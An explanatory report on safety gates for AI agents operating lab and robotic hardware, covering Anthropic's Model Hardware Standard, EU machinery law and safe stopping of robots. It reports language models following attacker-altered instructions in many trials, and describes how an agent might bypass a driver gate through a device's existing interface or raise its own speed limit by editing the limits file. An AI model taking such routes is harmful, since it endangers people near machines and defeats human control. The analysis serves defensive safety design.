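The tests were small and used neither a robot nor a simulator. In 240 trials, two language models produced 109 actions outside the signed mission, and the gate rejected all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the attacker's changes in about 20% of its trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 70%, which is a good reason not to rely on the planner's own refusals. But the attacks changed details that the gate compares directly with the mission, so the result mainly confirms that the comparison works.

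There is even less evidence about needless refusals. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in the controlled test, but a sample that small is compatible with a refusal rate of up to 35%. An early run exposed a more basic weakness. The gate let the robot return to base when its battery was not low, because the mission did not include a low battery as a condition for returning. It rejected the same action once the researchers added the condition.

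### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS). MHS gives AI agents a shared way to operate devices such as microscopes, robot arms and liquid handlers, which move small volumes of liquid between containers. Connecting such equipment usually takes weeks or months, and Anthropic reports that MHS reduces this to hours or minutes.

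Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own language. Users describe the device in ordinary language, either by writing a description or by answering an agent's questions. The driver then generates a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a file that limits the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy robot arm.

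#### Where the limits take effect

The announcement refers to safety limits that "will be enforced", but does not specify which component enforces them. Suppose the file limits an arm to 0.25 metres per second and the agent requests 0.5. If the file only informs the agent of the limit, the agent can ignore it and move the arm too fast. If the driver checks every command against the limit, it acts as a gate and can block the request. If the arm's own controller enforces the same limit, the arm stays within it even when a command bypasses the driver.

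An agent can use MHS through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting AI models to software), typed commands, or code. One gate can cover all three routes if they all lead to the driver. But MHS works with devices that already have a programming interface, and that interface may still be there after MHS is installed. An agent that can run code on the same computer might be able to use it directly, bypassing the gate. Anthropic's announcement does not cover whether installing MHS closes that route, so a laboratory would have to check.

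It also does not specify who may edit the file. If the agent that operates the arm can also change its description, it can raise its own speed limit, much as the Therac-25's setup routine could disable the check on itself. A mistake in the agent's interview with the user could also put the wrong limit in the file. It would be safer for a person to confirm the limits and for the driver to keep them where the agent can read but not change them.

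Limits on individual devices also cannot prevent every accident, because an arm and a liquid handler may each stay within their limits and still collide. A rule against such collisions depends on the positions of both machines, so a gate that checks each device separately cannot enforce it. One early user, a PhD student at the University of Washington, integrated two such machines so that they can hand over plates without colliding.

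#### Scripts that run without the model

A language model is too slow to supervise every step of a fast process, so an agent using MHS can write a script of driver commands and let it run. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it understood the process. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help.

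A fixed script has safety advantages because engineers can read it, test it and run the same version every time, which is impossible with a model that writes new commands at each step. But the model is no longer monitoring for anything unusual while the script runs, so the script will react to a spilled sample or a jammed plate only if its author included a check for that problem.

Scripts also make human approval less effective. A person who approves "align the laser" approves hundreds of possible movements at once, and conditions may change before the last one. A gate in the driver could still check each movement, whether it comes from the model or a script. The gate would also limit the damage if the agent's software let device commands through while waiting for approval, as several frameworks did with refunds.

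#### Foam that looked like a software fault

Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to automate a standard test for the amount of protein in a sample. Some samples foamed and caused errors, and Claude mistook these errors for software bugs. The researchers had to guide it to recognise that the problem was physical and that only a physical correction could solve it. Anthropic cites this as an example of why such work still needs expert oversight.

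The system had detected a problem, but the agent misdiagnosed it. An agent that can also decide when a problem is over may change the code, rerun the test and continue with a sample that is still foaming. A successful rerun would be weak evidence that the change had worked, because the foam might have settled or affected a different sample. Engineers at the Saudi petrochemical plant made the opposite mistake when they took an intrusion for a mechanical failure.

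Anthropic also promotes the ability of agents to recover from some hardware errors without human help. This is probably fine for errors with a known cause and a harmless remedy. For unfamiliar errors, the foam case is a good argument for having a person or an independent measurement confirm the agent's explanation, because a camera image of foam is better evidence than the absence of an error message.

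### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. According to a European Parliament summary, it requires manufacturers to have a third party assess compliance for safety components, and for safety systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same requirement applies to four other categories.

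This category concerns learned software that performs a safety function. If a language model proposes movements and a conventional gate makes them safe, the model does not fall into the category merely because it has learned from data, but a learned gate might. The phrase "self-evolving" leaves some room to argue about whether the category includes a model that does not change after the manufacturer has trained it.

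TNW suggests that whoever writes an MHS file may have written a regulated safety component, and that manufacturers can no longer self-certify in high-risk categories. The first claim is plausible if a driver uses the file to enforce limits, because the Regulation lists software that ensures safety functions as a safety component. But a fixed speed limit involves no machine learning, so including one would not by itself put the file in the machine-learning category.

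The Regulation also covers several of the questions that MHS leaves open:

- Connecting another device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Manufacturers must identify software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption.
- The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.
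- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation. This also applies while the machine is learning.
- Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where the circumstances and risks call for it.

An agent that could raise the speed limit of a dangerous arm would conflict with the fourth requirement. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, the Regulation also requires the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. The machine must be able to record data on its software's safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data for a year.

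The law also requires an emergency stop to stay in force until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. After other stops, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. The law therefore permits rules that close an anomaly automatically, but the manufacturer has to show that they are safe.

If an autonomous mobile machine has a remote supervisor, the supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see the area directly or indirectly. The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions when it receives a remote order. A remote person, or an agent using the same connection, therefore cannot replace the gate on the machine.

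These requirements state what a machine must achieve and mostly leave the method to the manufacturer. "Adequately protected" could mean a password in one machine and separate hardware in another. If current technology cannot meet an objective, the Regulation requires the design to come as close to it as possible.

### Why cutting the power may not be safe

The simplest fallback is to switch off the motors, but a robot arm that is holding something may then drop it. An arm holding a 10 kg part 0.8 metres out from its shoulder joint needs about 78 newton-metres of torque at that joint to support the part. Without power, a brake has to provide that torque, and a spring can close the brake. The gripper also needs a way to keep its hold without power, because a suction gripper may let go when its pump stops.

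The Machinery Regulation requires that no moving part, and nothing the machine is holding, falls or flies off when the power fails. Under the Regulation, a normal stop brings the machine safely to rest and then cuts the energy to its actuators. If the power has to stay on for operational reasons, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An arm without suitable brakes has to stay powered while stopped, so its motors and their controller become part of the fallback.

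Legged robots have a harder problem because many of them need power to stay upright. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard for industrial robots that actively balance on legs or wheels and "could become unstable in the absence of power". If a 70 kg humanoid's legs gave way, its centre of mass could fall 0.9 metres in about 0.4 seconds, with around 600 joules of energy. Cutting the power could therefore injure someone standing next to the robot.

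Existing standards do not fill the gap. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, the standard for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and a third standard does not cover industrial workplaces. The ISO document was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a manufacturer in the working group, the work began in July 2025 and should take three years. It would then finish about a year and a half after the EU Regulation takes effect. The draft excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places.

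A legged robot could instead kneel or sit down before it switches off its motors. Its battery, leg motors, balance sensors and balance software must all keep working until it is down, so the gate must cut off the language model without cutting off the balance controller. This is easy if the model only sends instructions such as "walk to the door" to a separate controller. It is much harder if a single neural network both interprets the instructions and moves the legs, because blocking that network also stops the robot from balancing unless there is a backup.

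Kneeling does not help if the anomaly is a broken leg motor or a faulty balance sensor. The robot may fall whatever the software gate does, so the remaining protection is to keep people at a distance or build the robot so that a fall does little harm. A low, four-legged robot that can rest on its belly has a large advantage over a tall humanoid in this situation.

The right fallback may also change from moment to moment. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) notes that stopping a physical action halfway can create new risks. It advises companies to define approved ways of ending each action, test them by withdrawing the robot's permission at random points and comparing what it does with the plan, and document how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

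Tests that stop a robot at random moments can miss a short dangerous period, just as testing missed the Therac-25's faults. If stopping would make the robot fall during only a tenth of a second of a 20-second movement, testers would need about 600 trials for a 95% chance of finding the problem. They should therefore also choose some stopping moments deliberately, such as when the robot has one foot in the air or is passing a load from one hand to the other.
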